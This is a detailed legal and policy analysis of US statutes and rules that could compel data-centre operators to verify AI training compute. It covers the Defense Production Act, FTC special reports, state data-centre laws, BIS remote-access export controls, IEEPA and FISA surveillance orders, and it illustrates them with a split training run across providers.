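Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress extends it. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), but it let the Act lapse in October and November 2025. A law passed that November revived it until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and the annual defence bill then extended it to 30 September 2026.

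President Trump signed the latest extension in early September 2026 as part of a stopgap funding law. The text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the end date to 11 December 2026, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities the signed law extended. At the end of October, The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) still described the December deadline as unresolved and another short extension as one of the likely outcomes.

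It is unclear whether section 705 would survive a lapse of the Act. The section lets the president use it while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. However, the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* provision ends the part of the Act that contains section 705, with exceptions that do not include it. The government could argue that the specific two-year period prevails. An operator under a continuing duty to log utilisation could reply that the power ends when the section granting it does. The government could more easily punish violations committed before the lapse, because under the Act termination does not defeat a prosecution for an earlier offence.

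A pending House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 30 September 2031, raise the maximum fine under section 705 to $100,000, and stop the president from using that section to obtain sensitive personal information. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but as of mid-August it had no companion bill in the Senate.

### How the Biden administration used section 705 for AI

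Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) explains that Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to collect information about AI. Developers had to report their largest training runs, how they protected the resulting models and how those models performed in safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power, and this duty covered operators even if they did not train models themselves.

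The order set the initial reporting threshold for a cluster at 10^20 operations per second, counting machines in a single data centre connected by a fast network. That equals 100,000 accelerators that each peak at 10^15 operations per second. In the example, each provider supplies 16,000 accelerators, which reach only 1.6 × 10^19, and even all 32,000 in one place would reach about a third of the threshold. The developer would have had to report its run, but neither operator would have had to report its cluster. A 100,000-accelerator cluster could complete the same run in about 32 days, so an operator threshold this high misses customers who use fewer chips for longer.

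Commerce began with a mandatory survey. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* reports that major developers and compute providers had sent in their first responses by the time the department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. The government therefore used section 705 to get information from operators, but because the companies answered, no court had to decide whether the section authorised the demand.

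The proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have made the survey a regular duty. The bureau is the part of Commerce that administers export controls and surveys of the defence industry. Companies would have had to notify it every quarter if they had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do either in the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them detailed questions to answer within 30 days. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, adds that companies with nothing to report would have had to confirm this every quarter. That would have helped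 enforcement, since a false confirmation is easier to prosecute than silence.

The proposal asked operators about their clusters, not about each customer's workloads. The reports would have shown that a site could handle a large run, which is useful for compute accounting. To check a particular developer's declarations, the bureau would have had to ask follow-up questions or subpoena the operator's billing records.

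President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the instruction to collect these reports. The revocation also removed the basis of the proposed rule, which Arnold & Porter's *Commerce, BIS Proposes Rule To Require Reporting From Companies* (2024) had traced to section 4.2 of the order. Commerce had not made the rule final, so it never bound anyone. The revocation did not change section 705 itself. As long as the Act is in force, a president could order the reports again without a vote in Congress. A successor could cancel that order just as quickly.

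### FTC special reports

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which does not expire, lets the FTC order companies to file special reports or answer specific questions in writing about their business, conduct and relations with other companies. The FTC often uses this power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and it also relied on it in *Morton Salt*. A company that does not file can face an enforcement suit and daily penalties, which begin 30 days after the FTC notifies it of the default.

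In January 2024 the FTC sent section 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to study the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Its staff report a year later described deals in which developers had agreed to spend much of the cloud companies' investment on those companies' own services. The FTC can therefore use a section 6(b) order to obtain the terms of a compute contract. It could order a provider to disclose how many accelerators it had reserved for a developer and for how long, but the FTC would have to connect the request to competition or consumer protection.

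It would be harder to turn this from a market study into routine verification, which requires the same figures at regular intervals. Section 6(b) allows annual reports, but under the Paperwork Reduction Act an agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more companies identical questions. The stored-records law would also restrict what cloud providers could say about individual customers. The FTC cannot publish trade secrets it obtains this way, which might reassure operators but would limit how far it could share the results with an outside verifier.

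### State laws and federal bills

State legislatures have written laws for frontier developers and for data centres, but the two sets of laws barely overlap. The table compares the main examples with two bills Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who has duties | Threshold | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers | Training above 10^26 operations | Safety plans and reports of serious incidents |
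| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Developers | Training above 10^26 operations | Safety plans and reports of serious incidents |
| California AB 1577 | Takes effect January 2027 | Data-centre owners or operators | 10 megawatts | Energy use, electrical capacity and floor area |
| Secure AI Act, S.5061 | Senate bill | Providers of frontier models | Based on what the model can do | Access for the National Security Agency before release |
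| Data Center Act, S.5054 | Senate bill | Data centres | 25 megawatts | Electricity, water and backup power |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act use compute to decide which developers they cover, but neither requires cloud providers to confirm the figures. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to keep the ability to shut down those customers' computing. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, omits these duties.

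California's AB 1577 binds operators, though its purpose is to help the state manage its electricity supply. It defines an owner or operator as whoever oversees daily operations for the whole facility, regardless of who rents space or hosts equipment there (quoted in Mondaq, 2026). In a colocation building this means the landlord, not the cloud company or developer that rents a room. Every year the landlord must tell the California Energy Commission the site's maximum load, the electrical capacity of its computing equipment and its total energy use, with figures for each month.

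Each half of the split run would need a site of about 16 megawatts, on the rule of thumb that 10,000 accelerators draw 10 megawatts. If the sites were in California, both would have to report. A verifier could use the monthly figures to estimate independently the most computing each site could have done, and to check whether the site was busy during the 100 days. The figures would not show which tenant used the power or whether that tenant was training a model. The commission may publish them only in anonymous, aggregated form, and may not reveal a specific customer's energy use. Reports from single-tenant sites would be the most informative, because the building's total is that customer's energy use, but they would also be the hardest to share for the same reason.

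Warner's Data Center Act would create a similar duty nationally, but its higher threshold would exclude both 16-megawatt sites unless they also held other equipment. The bill would require operators to report electricity and water use to two federal agencies, which would publish the figures, with penalties of up to $100,000 a day for knowing violations. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that the bill would also void confidentiality clauses that block the required disclosures. Operators often promise their customers secrecy, so a compute-reporting law would probably need to do the same.

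The bill's tax provisions, which deal more directly with AI workloads, would deny a tax break to many "AI data centers", meaning sites with at least one graphics processor where at least 20% of the facility is used for AI. Someone would have to work out what share of each site was used for AI, but the bill does not specify whether to measure floor space, electricity or computing time.

Warner's other bill, the Secure AI Act, would give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The weights would show the model's size, which would help a verifier estimate training compute, but the bill places no duty on the company that rented out the accelerators. King & Spalding thought neither bill was likely to pass in its current form before the end of the session. The executive branch has kept to voluntary arrangements. Executive Order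 14409, from June 2026, invites developers to submit models for cybersecurity testing and gives operators no duties.

### How far an agency can stretch an old statute

An agency that wanted to verify compute under one of these older laws would have to persuade a court that the law allowed it. From 1984 to 2024, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute as long as it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), telling judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The case was somewhat like a dispute over equipment in data centres. The federal fisheries regulator had required herring boats to carry monitors and pay for them, under a statute that mentioned monitors but did not clearly say that these boats had to pay. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without settling who should pay.

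The major questions doctrine also limits agencies. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political significance. The Court is particularly suspicious when an agency finds a large new power in an old and little-used provision. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that because of this doctrine and other rules of administrative law, an agency will need new legislation before it can run a licensing system for AI models. Their conclusion applies with much less force to a reporting rule, which, unlike a licensing system, would not stop a company from training or releasing a model.

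The government's best defence of a reporting rule is the wording of section 705, which expressly authorises the president to require reports and records from any person and to judge what is "appropriate". Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can use words like that to give an agency discretion, and a judge then checks only whether the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. The Commerce Department can also show that it has long surveyed defence-related industries under the same section.

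Section 705 could also support checks on what developers report. It covers information needed to enforce regulations made under the Act, so if Commerce lawfully required developers to declare their training compute, it could demand operators' records to check those declarations. If a court struck down the reporting rule, this argument would fail because the government would have no rule to enforce.

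An operator's best response would be that the Act concerns national defence and was never meant for AI safety. When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its rule, it said the reports would help ensure that AI was safe and reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and was at limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries, all of which it called imperative for national defence. A court would probably accept that argument for a periodic survey of large clusters, since the armed forces have an obvious interest in who has them. The connection to defence is harder to see if the government wants every operator to report every large customer indefinitely, including those training models to recommend films.

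A regulator can reduce the legal risk by asking for less information. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, suggest that monitoring built into chips should collect only a few critical facts, such as whether a run has passed the compute threshold, and not the training data. The same restraint would help a demand for operators' records pass the *Morton Salt* test and would make it look less like a new system of regulation. It would not help much with an order to install hardware that issues a receipt for each workload, because the government would have to defend that order using a section that mentions reports, records and inspections but not changes to the machines.

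## How do export controls make operators check their customers?

US export controls make access to advanced American chips depend on how a data centre uses them, so an operator that wants the chips has to find out who its customers are and convince its supplier that it has done so. The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and applies to data centres abroad that rent computing power to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The government can use it without going to court. However, the checks reveal much more about who a customer is than about what it computed, and they don't cover most American developers.

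### Chips in exchange for checks

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act covers exports, re-exports and "transfers (in-country)", according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a foreign country. US rules therefore still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States, and to any foreign company that holds it.

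Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes an exchange in which data centres check their customers and get controlled hardware in return. An operator in Norway could decline, and no American court would order it to answer questions about its customers, but it would have trouble buying its next shipment of chips. If it took the chips and then broke the conditions, the Bureau of Industry and Security could put it on the Entity List, which cuts companies off from American goods and technology. Wilful violations of the Export Control Reform Act carry fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, compared with $10,000 and one year under section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

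BIS had already used this method for chips going to China itself. Under licence conditions published in January (Federal Register, 2026), the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. A know-your-customer duty requires a company to establish who a customer is, who owns it and sometimes what it does with the service.

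### Why renting chips used to be exempt

For years BIS told cloud companies that renting out computing power was outside its rules. It took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and repeated it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a provider ships nothing to a customer who only uses its machines over a network.

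Whether export controls cover rented chips became important once the United States stopped selling its best chips to China. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) prohibited exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether that included a Chinese company renting time on them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose up the list of chip importers as companies there built data centres to sell computing power to Chinese customers.

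BIS took a first step against this in May 2025 with guidance on red flags, which are warning signs that an exporter must investigate before it ships. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that one red flag was a cloud provider training AI models for companies headquartered in China. But the guidance addressed the risk that the models would help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so it remained unclear how ordinary commercial training would be treated.

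BIS now says the 2023 rule always covered renting. It points to an existing licence requirement that applies when a restricted company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It urges companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable". An operator accused of an old violation could reply that BIS had twice published the opposite view.

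### The 12 million threshold

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, meaning it took effect before the public could comment. It adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre if it knows that the data centre gives or will give a restricted company access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

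TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a single chip's power. It is roughly the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum for a group of chips, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of 750 from the news site TechCrunch.

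Each accelerator in the split training run peaks at 10^15 FLOP per second. At 16 bits, that gives it a TPP of 16,000, so 750 accelerators reach the threshold of 12 million. Each provider's 16,000 accelerators have a combined TPP of 256 million, more than 21 times the threshold, and all 32,000 together have almost 43 times the threshold.

The threshold is also very low compared with those for training runs. At 40% utilisation, 750 accelerators would need about a year to do 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to do 10^26. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that BIS never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice the threshold without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That allowance was 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

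Aggregate TPP measures how much hardware a customer can use, not how long the customer uses it. A Chinese company that rents 32,000 accelerators for a day is over the threshold, while one that rents 700 for 46 days is under it, although both can do about the same amount of computing. An operator can apply the threshold without measuring utilisation, but learns little from it about the size of any training run.

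### Customers' customers and linked data centres

A restricted company could try to avoid the rule by having somebody else rent the chips. BIS therefore covers computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" a restricted company, directly or indirectly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when an unrestricted customer trains AI models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or merely provides models to one. A cloud provider in Norway might therefore need a licence to serve a Norwegian start-up that trains models for a restricted company. The provider would need to ask the start-up about its clients, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that many existing contracts give providers no right to that information.

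A company could also spread its computing over several sites, so the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which the rule defines as facilities whose networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. A cloud provider with three sites in one region would normally have to count them together. To stay under the threshold at every site, the developer in the example would have to spread its 32,000 accelerators over 43 sites without such links, which would make training one model very hard.

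The definition is less clear for sites with different owners. If a developer trains a single model at two rival providers at once and connects the sites over its own network, the sites share a workload. On a literal reading they may be linked, even if neither provider knows about the other. BIS also does not clearly say whether an operator must add together the capacity it provides to separate restricted customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies to document whatever method they choose.

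### How silence becomes knowledge

The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, which would normally reward exporters for not asking questions, so BIS presumes knowledge when the answers are missing. Suppose the Norwegian provider orders 16,000 accelerators from a server company. The server company must get enough information about how the provider checks its customers, including how it detects direct or indirect ownership from restricted countries. If the provider does not supply it, that is a red flag. Unless the server company resolves the red flag before shipping, BIS presumes that it knew the chips were for a restricted use. The company would then be shipping without a required licence, so it has a strong reason to refuse the order.

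The server company also has to keep records of the provider's checks. BIS can therefore use its ordinary powers over companies in the United States to investigate an American exporter and find records about a foreign provider's customers. According to National Law Review, the server company must also warn the provider that any later change to a restricted use will need BIS's permission.

The duties continue after the chips arrive. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer, even if the chips never leave the building. For example, a provider that bought its chips for Norwegian customers needs a licence before it rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese customer. The rule applies to whoever possesses the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. It is uncertain whether a colocation landlord possesses the machines its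 tenants install, since the landlord could reasonably argue that the tenants possess them and that it only supplies the room.

Operators that already had restricted customers when the rule came out must have a licence by 17 February 2027 if they provide a "significant volume" of computing power and want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". An application still pending on that date is not enough. BIS did not define a significant volume, but WilmerHale think it probably means the 12 million threshold.

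The rule lets operators serve a large restricted customer without a licence only if the computing power is used solely for a "commercial recommender system", software that ranks or suggests products and content. The system must not generate new content, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. This is the part of the rule closest to compute verification, because the exemption depends on the kind of work the machines do. Software that classifies workloads is still unreliable against a customer who disguises them, so BIS will probably have to rely largely on what the customer tells the operator and the operator tells the exporter.

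### Monthly reports from five countries

The same rule separately requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS thinks chips sent to these countries are especially likely to be diverted. Exporters do not need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but they must then send BIS a monthly report with detailed product information. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes reporting as the recipient's duty, but WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster both say it is the supplier's.

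BIS will learn from the reports how many chips of each type American companies are installing in the five countries. That would help with compute accounting, but the reports will not identify who rents the chips afterwards.

BIS also warned that it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or stricter licensing. This gives host governments a reason to collect their own data. The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia's trade minister had said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. If Malaysia does this, its government will hold two of the figures a verifier needs most, for both American-owned and other sites.

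### Whether Congress gave BIS this power

BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". It argues that it is regulating the use of a chip exported under its rules, which it has long been able to do. The opposing argument is that BIS is now regulating a service, and the Act covers only goods, software and technology.

BIS had already weakened its case by supporting the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would amend the 2018 Act to cover remote access to controlled items. WilmerHale infer that BIS thought it needed the change, and doubt whether it has the authority for every part of the rule. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide the question without deferring to BIS. The rule is legally strongest on new shipments, where a chip crosses a border, and weakest where it requires a licence to keep serving existing customers with chips that operators already have.

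According to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, after a unanimous committee vote. As of 18 November it had not become law. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. The bill would settle the doubt about foreign data centres. It could also cover a Chinese company renting accelerators in Virginia, because it would regulate access to the chip rather than the chip's movement.

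A court may not rule on the question soon. Congress exempted most of BIS's work under the Act from the usual procedure for challenging agency rules. A company would have to argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers, or wait until BIS tried to penalise it and then raise the point in its defence. Companies that depend on BIS for licences rarely want to do either.

### The unfinished rule for American cloud providers

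Section 744.24 does not cover foreign customers of data centres inside the United States, because a chip that stays in the country has not been exported. The AI Diffusion Rule partly covered this case. It controlled the export of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and warned American cloud providers to look for foreign-owned customers who might train a model in the United States and take the weights abroad. The November rule removed the control on weights.

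In January 2024, the Commerce Department also proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those customers' large training runs. Executive Order 13984 had told Commerce to require the identity checks. President Trump signed it in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets. Executive Order 14110 added the reporting requirement in 2023.

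Each provider would have had to run a customer identification programme, certify it to Commerce every year, and make its foreign resellers do the same. The provider would have collected every foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and identified the people who ultimately owned the account. If a foreign customer trained a large model that someone could use for cyberattacks, the provider would have had 15 days to report the training. Commerce could then have asked follow-up questions or restricted the customer's access.

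The proposal came closer to compute verification than the November rule does, because it would have required operators to report the training itself. It might still have missed the split training run, because Executive Order 14110 provisionally set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations and each half falls below that.

Commerce appears never to have finalized the proposal. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the training reports, but left in place his own 2021 order, which is the basis for the customer-identification rules. Commerce could probably still finalize those rules.

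### What the tariff ruling means for emergency powers

The 2021 order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Presidents have mostly used IEEPA for sanctions. They must renew each emergency every year or it lapses.

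In February 2026 the Supreme Court limited this power in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. President Trump had used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world. The Court held, six to three, that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Three of the six also relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough.

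The tariff ruling probably does not prevent a customer-identification rule. Such a rule imposes no tax, and IEEPA lets the president require "any person to keep a full record" of the transactions it covers and to report on them. That wording is more specific than anything the government could cite for tariffs. Cloud providers would have a better argument against the duty to report training runs, especially if Commerce used it to build a general system for overseeing AI. In that case, at least three justices would want clear permission from Congress.

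IEEPA would be almost useless for checking American developers. A provider might have to ask every customer for identification to find out which ones are foreign, and a court would probably accept that as necessary. But once the provider had established that a developer was American and had no foreign owner, the president's power over the transaction would normally end.

### The government's reasons and industry's objections

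The government argues for the November rule on the grounds that stopping a company from buying chips is pointless if it can rent the same chips elsewhere. In its press release, BIS (2026) describes the rule as bringing controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. The rule lists what BIS fears from models trained on rented chips, including better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

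Industry's main objections were to the AI Diffusion Rule. In April 2025 the chipmakers' trade association, SIA (2025), complained that the rule required licences for "a vast array of mainstream computing products", regardless of what customers did with them or how large their clusters were. BIS's November rule addresses some of that criticism. It has a cluster-size threshold, exempts recommender systems, and does not cover most sales to unrestricted customers outside the five named countries.

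The newer complaints are about how to comply. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say operators will need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers, and have only 90 days to get licences under a standard that BIS has not defined. Morrison Foerster single out the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as subjects for comment, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027. These are reasonable points, but operators already record which machines each customer rents, so finding out who is behind a customer will be harder than counting its chips. Local privacy law may also forbid an operator from passing on what it learns.

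### What a verifier would learn

The table applies section 744.24 to the split training run.

| Who is behind the run | Where the accelerators are | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| American developer | United States | No |
| Chinese developer | United States | No, because nobody has exported the chips |
| American developer with no restricted clients | Norway | No |
| Chinese developer | Norway | Yes, at both providers |
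| Norwegian developer training a model for a Chinese company | Norway | Yes, at both providers |

When a licence is needed, both providers must apply to BIS. Unlike the providers, BIS can then see that one developer is behind the two accounts and add the figures together, which would show that the developer had access to 32,000 accelerators. To estimate the size of the run, BIS would still need the dates and the utilisation, which the rule does not require operators to collect routinely.

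As a condition of an export licence, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could require an operator abroad to log utilisation and report each large customer's total computing in FLOP, or to use chips that report their own location. It already attaches conditions to chip exports to China, including tests by an independent laboratory before each shipment. The new conditions would extend export controls from identifying customers to measuring their computing, and would need no new statute if the courts accept BIS's view of its powers.

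The method depends on operators needing American chips. It becomes less effective as Chinese manufacturers improve, and it has little effect on an operator that already has all the hardware it wants and does no business in the United States. It also doesn't cover the case in the first row of the table, where an American developer rents American machines. BIS has no export to license there, and these rules give the cloud provider no reason to ask what its customer is training.

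## Can one order bind operators that nobody has yet identified?

One order can bind operators that nobody has yet identified, but only if a statute allows it. Congress has written three surveillance laws that work this way. The clause for roving intelligence wiretaps lapsed in 2020. The statute for collecting foreigners' communications lapsed in June 2026, and the programme now runs on a court approval that expires in March 2027. The pen-register law is still in force, but it covers where communications go, not how much computing a customer does. An order that followed an American developer's training run from one operator to the next would therefore need a new law, which could borrow most of its clauses from these three.

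### Generic orders and standing orders

A generic order binds any operator that officials serve with it, without naming each one in advance. A standing order continues over time and covers future events. An order can have one feature without the other. The 1976 pen-register order against New York Telephone was standing, because the company had to help for up to 20 days, but not generic, because it named the company. A subpoena to one provider for last month's invoices is neither generic nor standing.

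Verification needs both features when a developer can change suppliers. In the split training run, prosecutors open their investigation on day 40, when the developer is using 16,000 accelerators at each of two cloud providers. Suppose their orders name only those two providers, and on day 50 the developer moves the second provider's half of the work to a third provider. By day 100 the first provider has recorded about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the second and third about 2.8 × 10^25 each. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, but without the third provider's records prosecutors can account for only 8.3 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold.

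They could ask a judge for another order, but they would first have to find the third provider and draft an application, and by then the provider might have deleted its early utilisation readings. The developer could also move again. A generic order would let them serve the third provider as soon as they found it. But unless the order was also standing, it would cover only records that existed on the day of service.

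### Section 206 and the unnamed "other persons"

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs surveillance inside the United States to gather intelligence on foreign powers. Officials apply for orders to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which usually hears only the government's side. Until 2001, an order had to identify the place or facility under surveillance, and it could direct only identifiable third parties to help. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) explains that the law also generally prohibited telecommunications companies from assisting unless FISA authorised it. This meant that a company the order did not cover generally could not volunteer its help.

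Section 206 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 let the court direct unspecified "other persons" to help with surveillance. The court first had to find, from specific facts in the application, that the target's actions "may have the effect of thwarting the identification of a specified person". The government did not have to prove that the target was trying to avoid surveillance. An AI developer might change compute providers to get a lower price, and under the same wording a court could act on the effect of the move without deciding the reason for it.

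In *The USA PATRIOT Act’s “Roving” Electronic Surveillance Amendment*, Thomson (2004) drew on his experience as a federal prosecutor to defend the change. Criminal investigators once needed a separate wiretap order for each additional telephone a suspect used, and they often lost evidence while they applied. Congress later gave them roving wiretaps, and Thomson thought intelligence officers needed the same power. Critics feared that the broader orders would capture innocent people's conversations, especially because FISA allows officials to describe a target whose name they do not know.

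Congress later required officials to tell the court within 10 days after they began surveillance at a new facility or place, although the court could extend this to 60 days for good cause. They had to give the location, the facts that justified the new surveillance, any changes in how they would protect Americans' information, and the total number of places under surveillance. The judge therefore did not approve each company in advance but could track how widely the order was being used.

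Section 206 expired on 15 March 2020. The House had passed a renewal bill four days earlier and the Senate passed a different version in May, but they never agreed on a text. FISA's assistance clause went back to its October 2001 wording, under which the court can direct only a "specified" person. According to Liu, an order can still leave out the location if nobody knows it, but losing the power over unnamed companies may effectively rule out most new roving wiretaps. A grandfather clause preserves the power for investigations that began before the lapse and for possible offences that took place before it, but this exception covers fewer cases as the old investigations close. Congress does not appear to have revived section 206.

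Even at its broadest, section 206 would not have covered the developer in the example. FISA requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and understating its compute use does not make an American company either of these.

### Pen-register orders apply to any provider served

The criminal pen-register law, 18 U.S.C. 3123, has a simpler rule, which the PATRIOT Act also introduced. A federal court's order applies to any provider of wire or electronic communication service in the United States that is served with it and whose help may facilitate the surveillance, even if the order does not name that provider. An unnamed provider can ask for written or electronic certification that the order applies to it. Prosecutors do not have to show that the target is switching companies, and unlike section 206, this power has no expiry date.

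In the example, prosecutors could obtain a generic, standing order on day 40 and serve it on the third provider as soon as they identified that provider. The order's maximum term of 60 days would last until the training run ended.

However, the order would not give them utilisation readings. A colocation landlord that supplies only space and power could also argue that it is not a communication service, so the statute does not cover its electricity meters.

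A pen register could still help prosecutors find the third provider. To continue a half-finished run elsewhere, the developer has to copy the partly trained model to the new site. If it does so over the network, a pen register at the second provider would show that provider's machines sending data to the third provider's addresses. The prosecutors could then use other powers to ask for the computing records.

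### Section 702's yearly programme

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, allows the intelligence court to approve a surveillance programme without reviewing each target. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that explains how agencies will choose foreign targets abroad, limit what they keep about Americans and search what they collect. The court can approve it for up to a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the government can then send a written directive to any company that meets the statutory definition of an electronic communication service provider, requiring its help.

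The scale is very different from a roving wiretap's. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the intelligence director's office estimated there were 349,823 targets in 2025. A company can challenge a directive before the intelligence court, and the government can ask the same court to enforce it. A company that disobeys the resulting order can be held in contempt.

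Section 702's structure would suit routine compute verification better than a criminal order, because a court could approve the rules once a year and officials could serve directives on new operators as they appeared. But officials may not use section 702 to target Americans, including American companies. At most, they could use it to collect the communications of a foreign developer that rents accelerators in the United States.

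### Yahoo's challenge

An earlier version of this programme ran under the Protect America Act, a temporary law of August 2007 that let the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence authorise surveillance of people abroad for up to a year. Yahoo refused to comply with directives issued under the Act, and in November 2007 the government asked the intelligence court to compel it. The Act expired in February 2008, before the court had ruled.

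The court held that the directives were still binding and that it could still enforce them. It relied on a transition clause that kept directives "in effect until their expiration", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The government also won on the main question when the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review held, in *In re Directives* (2008), that foreign intelligence surveillance aimed at people reasonably believed to be abroad did not need a warrant. The published opinion left out Yahoo's name, which the government disclosed years later. Papers released in 2014 show that the government had threatened Yahoo with fines of $250,000 a day.

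An operator could cite the case to show that a company may raise its customers' constitutional rights as well as its own interests, because the appeals court let Yahoo do so. The decision would help a regulator less. The court's reasoning depended on the surveillance being for foreign intelligence and on its targets being outside the country, so the decision would not justify a warrantless search of an American developer.

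### The 2024 change and the data centre behind it

A company that the government has not named also went to court over section 702 and won. It argued that some of its services did not make it an electronic communication service provider. The intelligence court agreed in 2022 and the court of review affirmed the ruling in 2023, according to ODNI's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order and Related 2023 Opinion*. According to Haska (2024), the appeal judges found that the service did not let users send or receive electronic communications, and that the company was not a communication provider with access to such communications. They added that Congress could update the law to fit the modern internet. Journalists later reported that the dispute involved a data centre.

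Congress changed the definition in April 2024 through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The old catch-all category covered communication providers with access to communications. According to the Congressional Research Service, the new one covers any other service provider with access to equipment that is or could be used to send or store communications. Congress excluded dwellings, community facilities, food service establishments and public accommodations such as hotels.

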